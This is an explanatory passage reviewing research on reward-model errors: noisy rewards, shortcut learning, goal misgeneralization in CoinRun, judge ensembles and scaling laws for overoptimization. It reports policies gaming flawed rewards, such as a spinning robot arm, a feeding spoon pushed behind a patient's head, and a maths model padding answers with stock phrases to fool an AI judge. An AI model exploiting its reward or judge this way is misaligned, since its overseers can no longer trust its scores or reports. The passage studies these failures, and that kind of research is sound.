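The result with 40 percent flips doesn't show that this much noise is generally harmless. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model only for using phrases such as "First I need to", whether or not its answers were correct. It reached 70.21 percent before declining, as its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of room to answer. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require checking the answers. Correct grading scored about 5.6 points higher than the phrase reward, and the run with 40 percent flips beat the phrase reward by only about a third of that.

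*Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports this reading. It reports that models can improve on tasks they already handle well even when the rewards are random, and that how much noise they tolerate depends on this prior ability. Random rewards have J = 0, so the improvement can't have come from information in the reward.

Weaker models do worse under random error. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent flips in experiments by Lv and colleagues, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning. A likely reason is that a weak model produces few correct answers to reward. With 30 percent flips, 70 percent of rewarded responses are correct if the model is right half the time, but only 11 percent are correct if it is right 5 percent of the time. The average update may still be in the right direction, but the noise in any one batch can easily outweigh it.

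More responses per question would help, but the number required rises quickly as the difference to be detected shrinks. Rad and colleagues' equation describes the average over unlimited responses. With a limited number, detecting a difference one-fifth as large with the same reliability takes about 25 times as many responses, so learning from a grader with J = 0.2 takes far more responses than learning from a clean one.

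The distribution of errors also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that in Plesner and colleagues' experiments, flipping up to 15 percent of whole groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping 10 percent of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. Lv and colleagues expected the opposite, that flipping individual responses would be milder than flipping whole questions. One possible explanation is that a group of all-correct responses normally gives the policy no learning signal, and still gives none if the whole group is flipped, whereas a single flip makes one correct response look worse than the others. At a 10 percent flip rate, 57 percent of groups of eight contain at least one flipped response.

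A KL penalty turns some of the delay into a permanent loss. In Rad and colleagues' model, training with a penalty settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back to the starting policy. Noise weakens only the pull of the reward, so the policy ends up closer to where it began. El Mansouri, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, trained models with a penalty for a fixed number of passes. Random flips lowered their scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the setup and the model. Part of this loss may have come from training without *clipping*, a standard limit on the size of each update, since restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

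Finally, errors do more damage if they repeat. The 150 steps Lv and colleagues plotted covered less than one pass through their 57,000 questions, so the model had little chance to memorize a wrong verdict. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used a harsher test, with only 2,048 questions per model and subject and some correct answers replaced with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the answers were corrupted. Llama models earned high training rewards but did worse on new problems, which suggests they had learned the wrong answers.

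Even the Qwen result may be too optimistic, because answers labeled wrong are sometimes correct. Earlier work had found that training on entirely incorrect answers reduced performance by only 5 percent. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) traced this small loss to correct answers left in the supposedly wrong data. With more careful filtering, the noise reduced test accuracy by over 9 percent, and current noise-correcting algorithms did not prevent the loss. The 2,048-question test could have the same flaw, because its wrong answers were those an automatic checker had rejected, and such checkers often reject correct answers in an unexpected format.

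## Shortcuts: when varied data supplies the missing counterexamples

A reward model can be badly wrong even if every label it learned from was right. This happens when the training data contain a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the data but isn't what makes it right. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies and deliberately chose wolf pictures that all had snow in them. The classifier then called an animal a wolf if there was snow and a husky if there wasn't. Other shortcuts were accidental. A skin-cancer classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and a pneumonia classifier was more likely to report the disease in X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients.

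Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of shortcut learning. They add that researchers have found related problems in comparative psychology, education and linguistics, so the tendency may be common to learning systems.

### Why held-out tests miss shortcuts

Developers usually test a model on *held-out* data, examples from the same source that they kept out of training. This catches overfitting, because the held-out examples lack the quirks of the training examples. But if every wolf picture has snow, the held-out wolf pictures have snow too, and a model that only detects snow passes the test. More pictures from the same source would reduce overfitting but leave the shortcut intact. In the terms used earlier, overfitting in a reward model is a sampling error and a shortcut is a coverage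 error.

Shortcuts are possible because more than one rule can fit the same data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) takes the term *underspecification* from D'Amour and colleagues. A training procedure is underspecified when its models do reliably well on held-out data from the training source but vary in how well they do elsewhere.

*Goal Misgeneralization* gives a small example in which an assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. Alice subtracts 1 from a flight's score for each unit of price, 5 for each stop and 3 for flying at night. The assistant learns a rule that also subtracts 5 for each stop, but adds 1 for each unit of price and 2 for flying at night.

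| Choice | Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Non-stop, night, price 7 | −10 | 9 |
| First | One stop, night, price 4 | −12 | 1 |
| First | One stop, day, price 8 | −13 | 3 |
| Second | Non-stop, night, price 8 | −11 | 10 |
| Second | One stop, night, price 5 | −13 | 2 |
| Second | One stop, day, price 7 | −12 | 2 |

Both rules pick the same flights as Alice. Each was the only non-stop flight on offer, so her choices show that she hates stops but show very little about her views on price or night flights. If all the flights on offer were non-stop, the assistant would favour expensive night flights, which Alice likes least. One choice between two non-stop daytime flights at different prices would correct this error, but a hundred more choices like the first two would not.

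If two rules fit the data equally well, a reward model could approach either one as its data grow. This complicates the definition of coverage error, which assumed a single limit. Which rule the model approaches depends on chance details, such as its initial weights, and on its *inductive biases*, the kinds of rule that the model and training algorithm tend to find.

### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

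Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how much damage a reward model can do after passing a held-out test. They used three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

For each task they proceeded as follows:

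1. They trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced between 0 and 100 percent of its actions with random ones. This produced runs that ranged from excellent to hopeless.
2. They compared every pair of runs by true reward, so no label was wrong. The largest dataset had 324 runs, which make 52,326 pairs.
3. They trained a reward model on the pairs and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs.
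4. They trained a new policy on the reward model's scores for a million steps, and another on the true reward for comparison.

| Task | Training pairs | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% | 82.7% |
| Reacher | 7,140 | 96.2% | 5.3% | 82.7% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 99.0% |
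| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | 43.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Itch scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% | 97.0% |
| Itch scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

With the most data, the reward models ordered 93 to 98 percent of test pairs correctly, but the policies trained on them did far worse than those trained on the true reward. The learned reward scored the bad policies above the good ones, so weak optimization wasn't the cause. On Reacher, it gave the failing policy 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. Tien and colleagues call it *reward misidentification* when a learned reward has low test error but optimizing it produces poor results under the true reward.

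They conclude that the problem persists as the data grow. That fairly describes the results for Reacher and itch scratching, but success at feeding rose about tenfold. On a fourth task, making a simulated robot run, the rewards learned from the two larger datasets roughly agreed with the true one. The true reward there depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the reward model's inputs. The number of pairs also overstates how varied the data were, since all 52,326 comparisons came from the same 324 runs.

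The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun. In the training data, faster joint movement came with slightly higher reward, so the reward model learned to add a little reward for speed. This hardly affected how it ranked the training runs, because their speeds didn't vary much. But the policy could spin much faster than any of those runs, so its reward for speed outweighed everything else. Removing inputs irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance.

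### The spoon behind the head

In the feeding task, the shortcut involved an input that the reward model needed. If d is the spoon's position minus the mouth's, measured from front to back, then d is negative while the spoon is in front of the face. The true reward falls with distance from the mouth, so it contains a term like −|d|, but the reward model learned something closer to d.

The rewards −|d| and d are identical until the spoon reaches the mouth. At 30, 10 and 2 centimetres short of it, both give −30, −10 and −2. At 20 centimetres past it, −|d| is −20 but d is +20, which is higher than any score the spoon gets before reaching the mouth. So the policy pushed the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even behind it.

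Most of the training runs approached from the front. Adding more of these would not help, because both rules rank them in the same order. The data needed are runs in which the spoon overshoots, paired with runs in which it stops near the mouth. A judge would prefer stopping 2 centimetres short to overshooting by 20, and that preference contradicts the signed rule. Random actions produced a few overshoots, and the larger datasets presumably contained more, which may be why success rose.

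Itch scratching was harder to fix. Tien and colleagues tried more data, larger reward models, perfect labels and the removal of irrelevant inputs, and the policy still couldn't scratch. A scratch requires contact with the right spot, enough movement since the last contact and not too much force. Performance became much better once they added an input that directly recorded whether the robot had just scratched. The reward model's earlier inputs already contained all the necessary information, but the model apparently couldn't combine them into the right concept, so a lack of examples was not the only problem.

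Sometimes the reward model's inputs lack the information it needs. In a separate feeding experiment, which went much better than the one in the table, policies succeeded 97.3 percent of the time when the reward model could observe everything the preferences depended on. When it couldn't observe the food, they succeeded 4.0 percent of the time, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the contents. More varied runs would not help a reward model whose inputs don't show whether the spoon is full or empty.

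Larger reward models did not reliably fix the problem either. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards on a scale where 0 means they are equivalent. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on situations from the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on situations that policies reached during optimization (0.707 against 0.598).

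Noisy labels also made the shortcuts worse. In one test, simulated users picked the worse run in under 3 percent of comparisons. Test accuracy stayed high but policy performance fell sharply, and a larger noisy dataset appeared to do more harm than a smaller one. Averaging out random error therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy if the reward model is also extrapolating from a shortcut. In a preliminary test, fresh labels on the policy's own runs didn't fix the problem either, though the next section describes cases where they help.

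### When low test error limits the damage

*Regret* is how much less intended reward a policy gets than the best available policy. Low test error limits regret only if optimization doesn't make rare outputs much more common.

Let δ be the average size of the reward model's error on outputs like those in its training data. Suppose a policy makes no output more than C times as likely as it was in those data. Its average error is then at most Cδ. The policy that scores best on the learned reward can beat a truly better one only if errors raise its own score or lower the better one's. This gives:

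regret ≤ (C for the chosen policy + C for the best policy) × δ

A good test result can be misleading. Suppose one output in a million has an error of 100 points and the rest have none. The average error is 0.0001, and a test on a few thousand outputs would almost certainly miss the bad one. But a policy that produces only that output has C equal to a million, so its average error is 100.

For best-of-n, C can't exceed n if the training data came from the same policy, because drawing n outputs raises any output's chance of being chosen by at most a factor of n. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a much tighter limit for errors that average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Expected regret relative to the best of the n outputs is then at most 2√(2v log n), where v is the error variance. With normally distributed errors of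 standard deviation 0.1 and n = 100, this limit is about 0.6, while the general formula only guarantees that regret is below 16.

Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit on C, and a KL penalty doesn't impose one. In the heavy-tailed example in the previous section, an output's probability rose from one in a billion to 1 percent, which makes C ten million, yet the KL divergence was only about 0.15 nats.

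Test accuracy is even less informative than average error, because it depends only on which output of a pair scored higher, not by how much. Tien and colleagues found that some reward models with 99.5 percent validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5 percent.

### Correct rewards and wrong goals

A policy can learn a shortcut even if its reward is correct. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can practise on an unlimited number of them. With enough levels and training time, agents learned to play all of them near-optimally. But in these levels, always running right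 works as well as looking for the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In this kind of failure, called *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

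Developers can tell a shortcut from reward exploitation by checking the score the agent earns when it fails. The spinning Reacher arm earned a high score from its learned reward, so the error was in the reward. The CoinRun agent earns a low score when it misses the coin, so its reward is correct and the error is in the policy.

An agent can also collect coins by accident, so its success rate needs a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got randomly placed coins 59.13 percent of the time, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent ran straight past coins, and its small advantage could come from its skill at staying alive.

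More levels of the same kind don't fix this. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent trained on almost 100 million levels, a thousand times as many, that still usually ignored a coin in the middle of the level. The agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible.

Small changes to the coin's position were much more effective. The same researchers found that placing it at random within the last fifth of each training level produced agents that could find it anywhere. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by randomizing the coin's position in just 2 percent of levels and keeping it at the end of the rest. Further randomization helped more.

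The number of levels still matters. Langosco and colleagues point out that agents without varied training environments tend to memorize sequences of actions, which fail as soon as something moves. CoinRun comes from Procgen, a suite of games that researchers designed with generated levels to prevent this. Varied obstacles teach an agent to handle new obstacles, but not which goal to pursue. This variety can even make goal misgeneralization possible, since an agent must be fairly competent to reach the wrong place reliably.

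Two parts of one agent can learn different shortcuts from the same levels. In these experiments, one part of each agent chose actions and another, the *critic*, estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate fell.

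Other experiments show that the goal an agent most readily learns from its data isn't always the intended one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Nothing in its training favoured shape over colour, so a developer who cared about shape would have needed to train it on lines of other colours too.

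Large language models can make the same kind of mistake from a few examples. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a test in which researchers showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten dialogues about evaluating expressions. Each expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the model had to ask the user for their values. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" An example with no unknowns would have shown that the task doesn't always require a question.

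### Can varied reward models replace varied data?

If the data fit several rules, a developer could train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, in the hope that they learn different rules. The policy's reward might be their average score, so an output that exploits one model's mistake would gain little if the others didn't share it. This would be a convenient substitute for more varied data because it requires no new labels.

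Eisenstein and colleagues tested for underspecification at three model sizes. At each size, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned five reward models from each, again varying the seed. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest reward models averaged 71.4 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. This was true at every size, so larger models did not remove the underspecification.

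Ensembles did help when the largest reward models picked the best of several summaries. A single model's choices beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 87.3 percent for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90 percent for one whose members differed in pretraining. A larger reward model judged the summaries, and it might share some of the ensembles' mistakes because it was trained on the same preference data. However, a separate language model not trained on those data also favoured the ensembles.

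The ensembles failed where their members made the same mistake. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. The raters had not favored lists, yet the ensemble rewarded them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. Adding some comparisons between list answers and equally good prose might well fix this.

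Policies trained for factual consistency also wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, a failure that would probably persist with more data. A summary that says less has fewer chances to contradict its source, so even a perfect judge of consistency would rate it highly. The remedy is to reward informativeness as well.

Afrin and Shihab explain the limits of ensembles by splitting each judge's error into a part c that all judges share and a part u that is independent for each judge. For J judges:

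variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u)

Suppose each judge's error has a shared part and an individual part, each with variance 0.5. The total error variance is 1 for one judge, 0.6 for the average of five, and 0.505 for the average of a hundred. Adding judges doesn't reduce the shared part. Because that part doesn't show up as disagreement, judges can agree closely and all be wrong.

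They also prove that scores alone can't reveal the judges' shared error, much as votes couldn't reveal the bias shared by Ferrara and colleagues' annotators. Finding the error requires outside evidence of quality.

In the researchers' tests with real models, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. If the average correlation between errors stayed the same as the panel grew, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to about 1.8. These figures may be too low, because the researchers measured errors against another AI judge, whose noise looks like an error shared by the whole panel.

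In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics without using the correct answers to set the reward. Instead, the reward for each solution rose with the probability that a model assigned to "yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, almost matching training with known answers. When they continued training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with stock phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

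They then averaged the verdicts of four models from different developers. The reward became smoother, but the late collapse still happened because the policy found phrases that most of the judges accepted. Showing the judge the correct answer for 1 percent of the problems largely prevented the collapse, and with 10 percent, accuracy stayed stable. The problems were no more varied than before, but the judge could now check the answers to some of them, so an unfounded claim to be correct no longer worked on those problems.

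### What the added data must contain

To remove a shortcut, new data must include cases where the shortcut and the intended feature lead to different results. These cases must also have enough effect on training. If they make up a share α of the data and following the shortcut adds a loss of L in each, they add only αL to the average loss. In CoinRun, randomizing 2 percent of levels was enough despite the small α.

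A mild counterexample may not be enough. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze. When they always put the cheese in the top right corner, the mouse learned to go there. They then placed the cheese randomly within a region around the corner and enlarged the region step by step. The mouse got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that when the cheese is close to the corner, going to the corner first adds only a few steps, so L is small.

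*Goal Misgeneralization* gives another example, a game in which an agent earns reward for apples, loses it when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. Shields are worth collecting only while monsters remain. In 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always around, and the agent learned to value shields too highly. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting them after the monsters were gone. The short episodes had rewarded apples and never shields, so the agent had some evidence of the real goal, but overvaluing shields had reduced its reward only slightly. Training with 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, fixed the problem.

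Developers can also train more often on rare counterexamples. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses an algorithm that picks training levels with high regret, where the agent earns far less reward than it could have. An agent that follows a shortcut does badly on the levels that expose it, so in most tests the algorithm picked these levels more often than random sampling would. In a version of the cheese maze, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal when only 1 percent of levels distinguished it from the corner, and some succeeded with fewer. Random sampling failed at some percentages where these methods succeeded. The approach needs a correct reward because the algorithm uses it to calculate regret. With a flawed reward, the algorithm would look for levels where the agent could exploit the flaw more fully.

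For reward models, the equivalent is choosing which outputs to have people compare. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) designed a game in which an agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful runs end with the agent standing at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere.

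In their method, people rank the runs whose place in the ranking would give the reward model the most information. In a version of the game with lava, this raised the average return from 8.70 to 17.65 with the same number of comparisons. The standard deviation across five training runs fell from 12.83 to 1.97. It was high under ordinary training because some training runs learned the right reward and others learned the shortcut. The evidence that the method is better on average is fairly weak, and two other ways of choosing comparisons were often no better than the standard approach. Choosing comparisons well can help, but it can't supply a counterexample that is absent from the available runs.

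Developers also have to think of what to vary. *Goal Misgeneralization* imagines a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when Alice usually met friends in restaurants. The assistant might learn to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings where Alice prefers. None of its training conversations would have taken place during a pandemic, and few developers would have thought to include any that did. Every training set leaves many such conditions unvaried, so varied data works best against shortcuts that someone has already noticed or can easily anticipate.

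Finally, the evaluator must not favour the shortcut. *Goal Misgeneralization* discusses InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that was trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless but which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps its training included few harmful questions, and it learned to be informative whatever the question. In that case, more harmful questions, with labels that favoured refusal, would have supplied the missing counterexamples. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred the shoplifting advice. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labellers would have been divided. If most of them preferred such answers, more harmful questions would have reinforced the behaviour.

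## How overoptimization scales with data, model size and fresh judgements

A developer who has found the right kind of data still has to decide how much to collect and how hard to optimize against the reward model trained on it. Measuring that trade-off takes a very large number of judgements, because the true quality of the policy's outputs has to be assessed at every level of optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues avoided collecting that many human judgements by using a gold reward model in place of human judges, and many later studies follow their design.

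### The gold-model experiment

Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model scored both. The response with the higher score always counted as preferred, so the labels contained no random error. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers held out a tenth for testing.
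2. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the comparisons. These were the proxies.
3. They optimized policies against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning.
4. They scored the optimized outputs with the gold model to see whether the true reward had risen too.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, the one that scored highest on a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. The top answer of 30,000 was about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Results for a single prompt are erratic, but averages over many prompts form smooth curves, in which the proxy score keeps rising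 while the gold score rises and then falls.

### Two fitted curves

The researchers described these curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by the AI company Anthropic, explains why the square root is a natural choice. A small change to a policy alters its average reward in proportion to the size of the change, but its KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. Reward should therefore grow roughly linearly with d, at least at first, and Anthropic's training runs showed approximately this pattern.

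If R is the average gold score, measured from the starting policy's average, the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted are:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. If β were zero, the gold score would keep rising linearly without limit.

For best-of-n, the gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), and falls to zero at twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach. Halving β doubles the peak gain and moves the peak to 25 nats. Reaching that would take about 200 billion samples, so nobody using best-of-n would see the decline.

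For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β times that distance. Because α/β is in the exponent, a modest reduction in β moves the peak much further out. If β shrinks enough to raise α/β from 3 to 4, the policy can move 2.7 times as far before its gold score starts to fall, which corresponds to 7.4 times the KL divergence.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula fits well over most of the range but can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

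Gao and colleagues attribute lower α to random error, which shrinks gains without reversing them, and β mostly to extremal Goodhart. On this reading, β measures how quickly a reward model loses coverage as optimization proceeds. They inferred these links from the shape of the curves and did not measure the two kinds of error separately, but most of the results below fit their interpretation.

In their setup, policies trained with a KL penalty had the same gold score at a given KL divergence as those trained without one, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

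### Labels, repeated passes and model size

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. Beyond that point, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization.

The threshold could have arisen because a small dataset gives the reward model too few training steps. To check, the researchers compared four passes over 2,000 comparisons with one pass over 8,000, which takes the same number of steps.

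| Training data | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0.693 |
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

The repeated passes left the gold score after optimization unchanged, while the 8,000 distinct comparisons raised it substantially. So the reward model needed new comparisons rather than more training on the old ones. But 8,000 comparisons are also more varied than 2,000, so the test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from variety. The threshold of 2,000 probably isn't a general constant. Larger reward models didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass it, which contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues suspected that this was a quirk of their setup.

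Larger reward models were also more robust. With 90,000 comparisons, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, so size helped only through β. Larger models apparently scored unfamiliar outputs more accurately. In the robot experiments by Tien and colleagues, by contrast, a larger reward network was further from the true reward in the situations that policies reached. Pretraining is a likely reason for the difference, because a larger language model has learned more about text before it is trained on any comparisons, whereas a larger network trained only on robot runs has no such knowledge.

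Reward models also improve slowly with more human labels. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whether they reached it with more data or a larger model. That would be useful because validation loss is easy to measure. But it may hold only for reward models that have similar designs and learn from the same source, since Tien and colleagues' reward models scored well on held-out tests and still produced useless policies.

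Policy size made little difference to overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but the gold scores of the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gaps between proxy and gold scores were nearly identical. The more capable policy therefore did not appear to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. The comparison covered only two sizes, and the researchers considered both models too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They caution that the fitted curves may fail for policies that can.

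### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but didn't find a clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

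The simplified model has a large pool of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. The developer picks M pairs to compare without knowing their rewards. The starting policy also chooses responses without knowing their rewards, so its average gain is zero. The proof bounds the gain, Δ, in two separate ways.

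The limit from K comes from how far the policy can move. For any two probability distributions and any quantity f, the average of f under the new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t times the amount by which the chosen response's reward exceeds the mean, where t is any positive number. For normally distributed rewards, the average of e^f under the starting policy is at most e^(t²σ²/2), so:

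tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing the t that minimizes the right-hand side, t = √(2K)/σ, gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K). This bound would hold even if the policy knew every true reward.

The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels contain no information about the rest of the pool. Given the labels, the expected value of a response that nobody compared is therefore the average. The policy can do no better than to pick the best suitable response among those compared, and on average at most 2pM of the compared responses are suitable. The highest of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average. Adding one to the count allows for falling back on an average response, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

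Both limits apply at once, so:

Δ ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

A policy can come close to this ceiling. The developer takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which uses no more than M comparisons and reveals their full ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked suitable response from a random sample small enough to stay within K. For large budgets, the gain is within a factor of about 1.4 of the ceiling. If the labels are noisy, the developer can rank responses by the share of comparisons each one wins. Each response is compared with many others, so the random errors largely cancel and the gain grows at the same rate.

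The table gives the ceiling for p = 1, when every response in the pool suits every prompt. The middle column shows the KL divergence beyond which data becomes the limit.

| Comparisons (M) | KL divergence where data becomes the limit | Ceiling on the true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6.4 nats | 3.58σ |
| 3,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.17σ |
| 30,000 | 11.0 nats | 4.69σ |
| 300,000 | 13.3 nats | 5.16σ |
| 3,000,000 | 15.6 nats | 5.59σ |

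With 3,000 comparisons, the ceiling is 4.17σ. Adding another 297,000 raises it by less than 1σ, or about 24 percent.

The middle column also implies that the KL budget, which limits how far to optimize, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A hundredfold increase in data therefore justifies about 4.6 extra nats. For best-of-n, the number of samples can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. A policy gains nothing more from the labels once it exceeds the budget, but stopping well below it leaves some of their information unused.

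Relevance matters as much as the amount of data, because p and M appear in the formula only as a product. If one in a hundred compared responses is relevant to a typical prompt, 300,000 comparisons have the same ceiling as 3,000 that are all relevant.

The theorem limits how much a policy can gain, but it doesn't explain why the gold score eventually falls. In the proof, the proxy gives each response its expected true reward given the labels, so a response that nobody compared gets the average. Optimizing too far against such a proxy wouldn't improve the true reward, but it wouldn't reduce it either. The decline in Gao and colleagues' curves requires a proxy that scores some unfamiliar responses too high, as real reward models do.

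### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, had a 4-billion-parameter model write 600 responses to each, and paired the responses into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

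For the evaluation, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. At each dataset size, they tried many values of n in best-of-n and recorded the highest average gold score. They also tried reweighting the sampled responses in favour of those with high proxy scores, which approximates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold scores, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for a straight line in M, so the returns to data clearly diminish very fast. But a curve based on log M explained 99.0 percent, and the researchers couldn't distinguish it from √(log M) with their statistical test. For the two larger reward models, √(log M) fit better on that test when the labels were exact.

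The distinction has some practical importance because the gain in true reward from each tenfold increase in data stays constant under log M but shrinks under √(log M). Over the range that Aouad and colleagues tested, the two curves have almost the same shape, and telling them apart for small reward models would require far more data.

The pattern also held with noisy labels, which the researchers drew at random using the Bradley-Terry formula. This reversed 33.6 percent of the labels, mostly in close comparisons. The fits were slightly looser, at about 95 percent for the smallest reward model and 95 to 96 percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. The researchers did not run the largest reward model with noisy labels.

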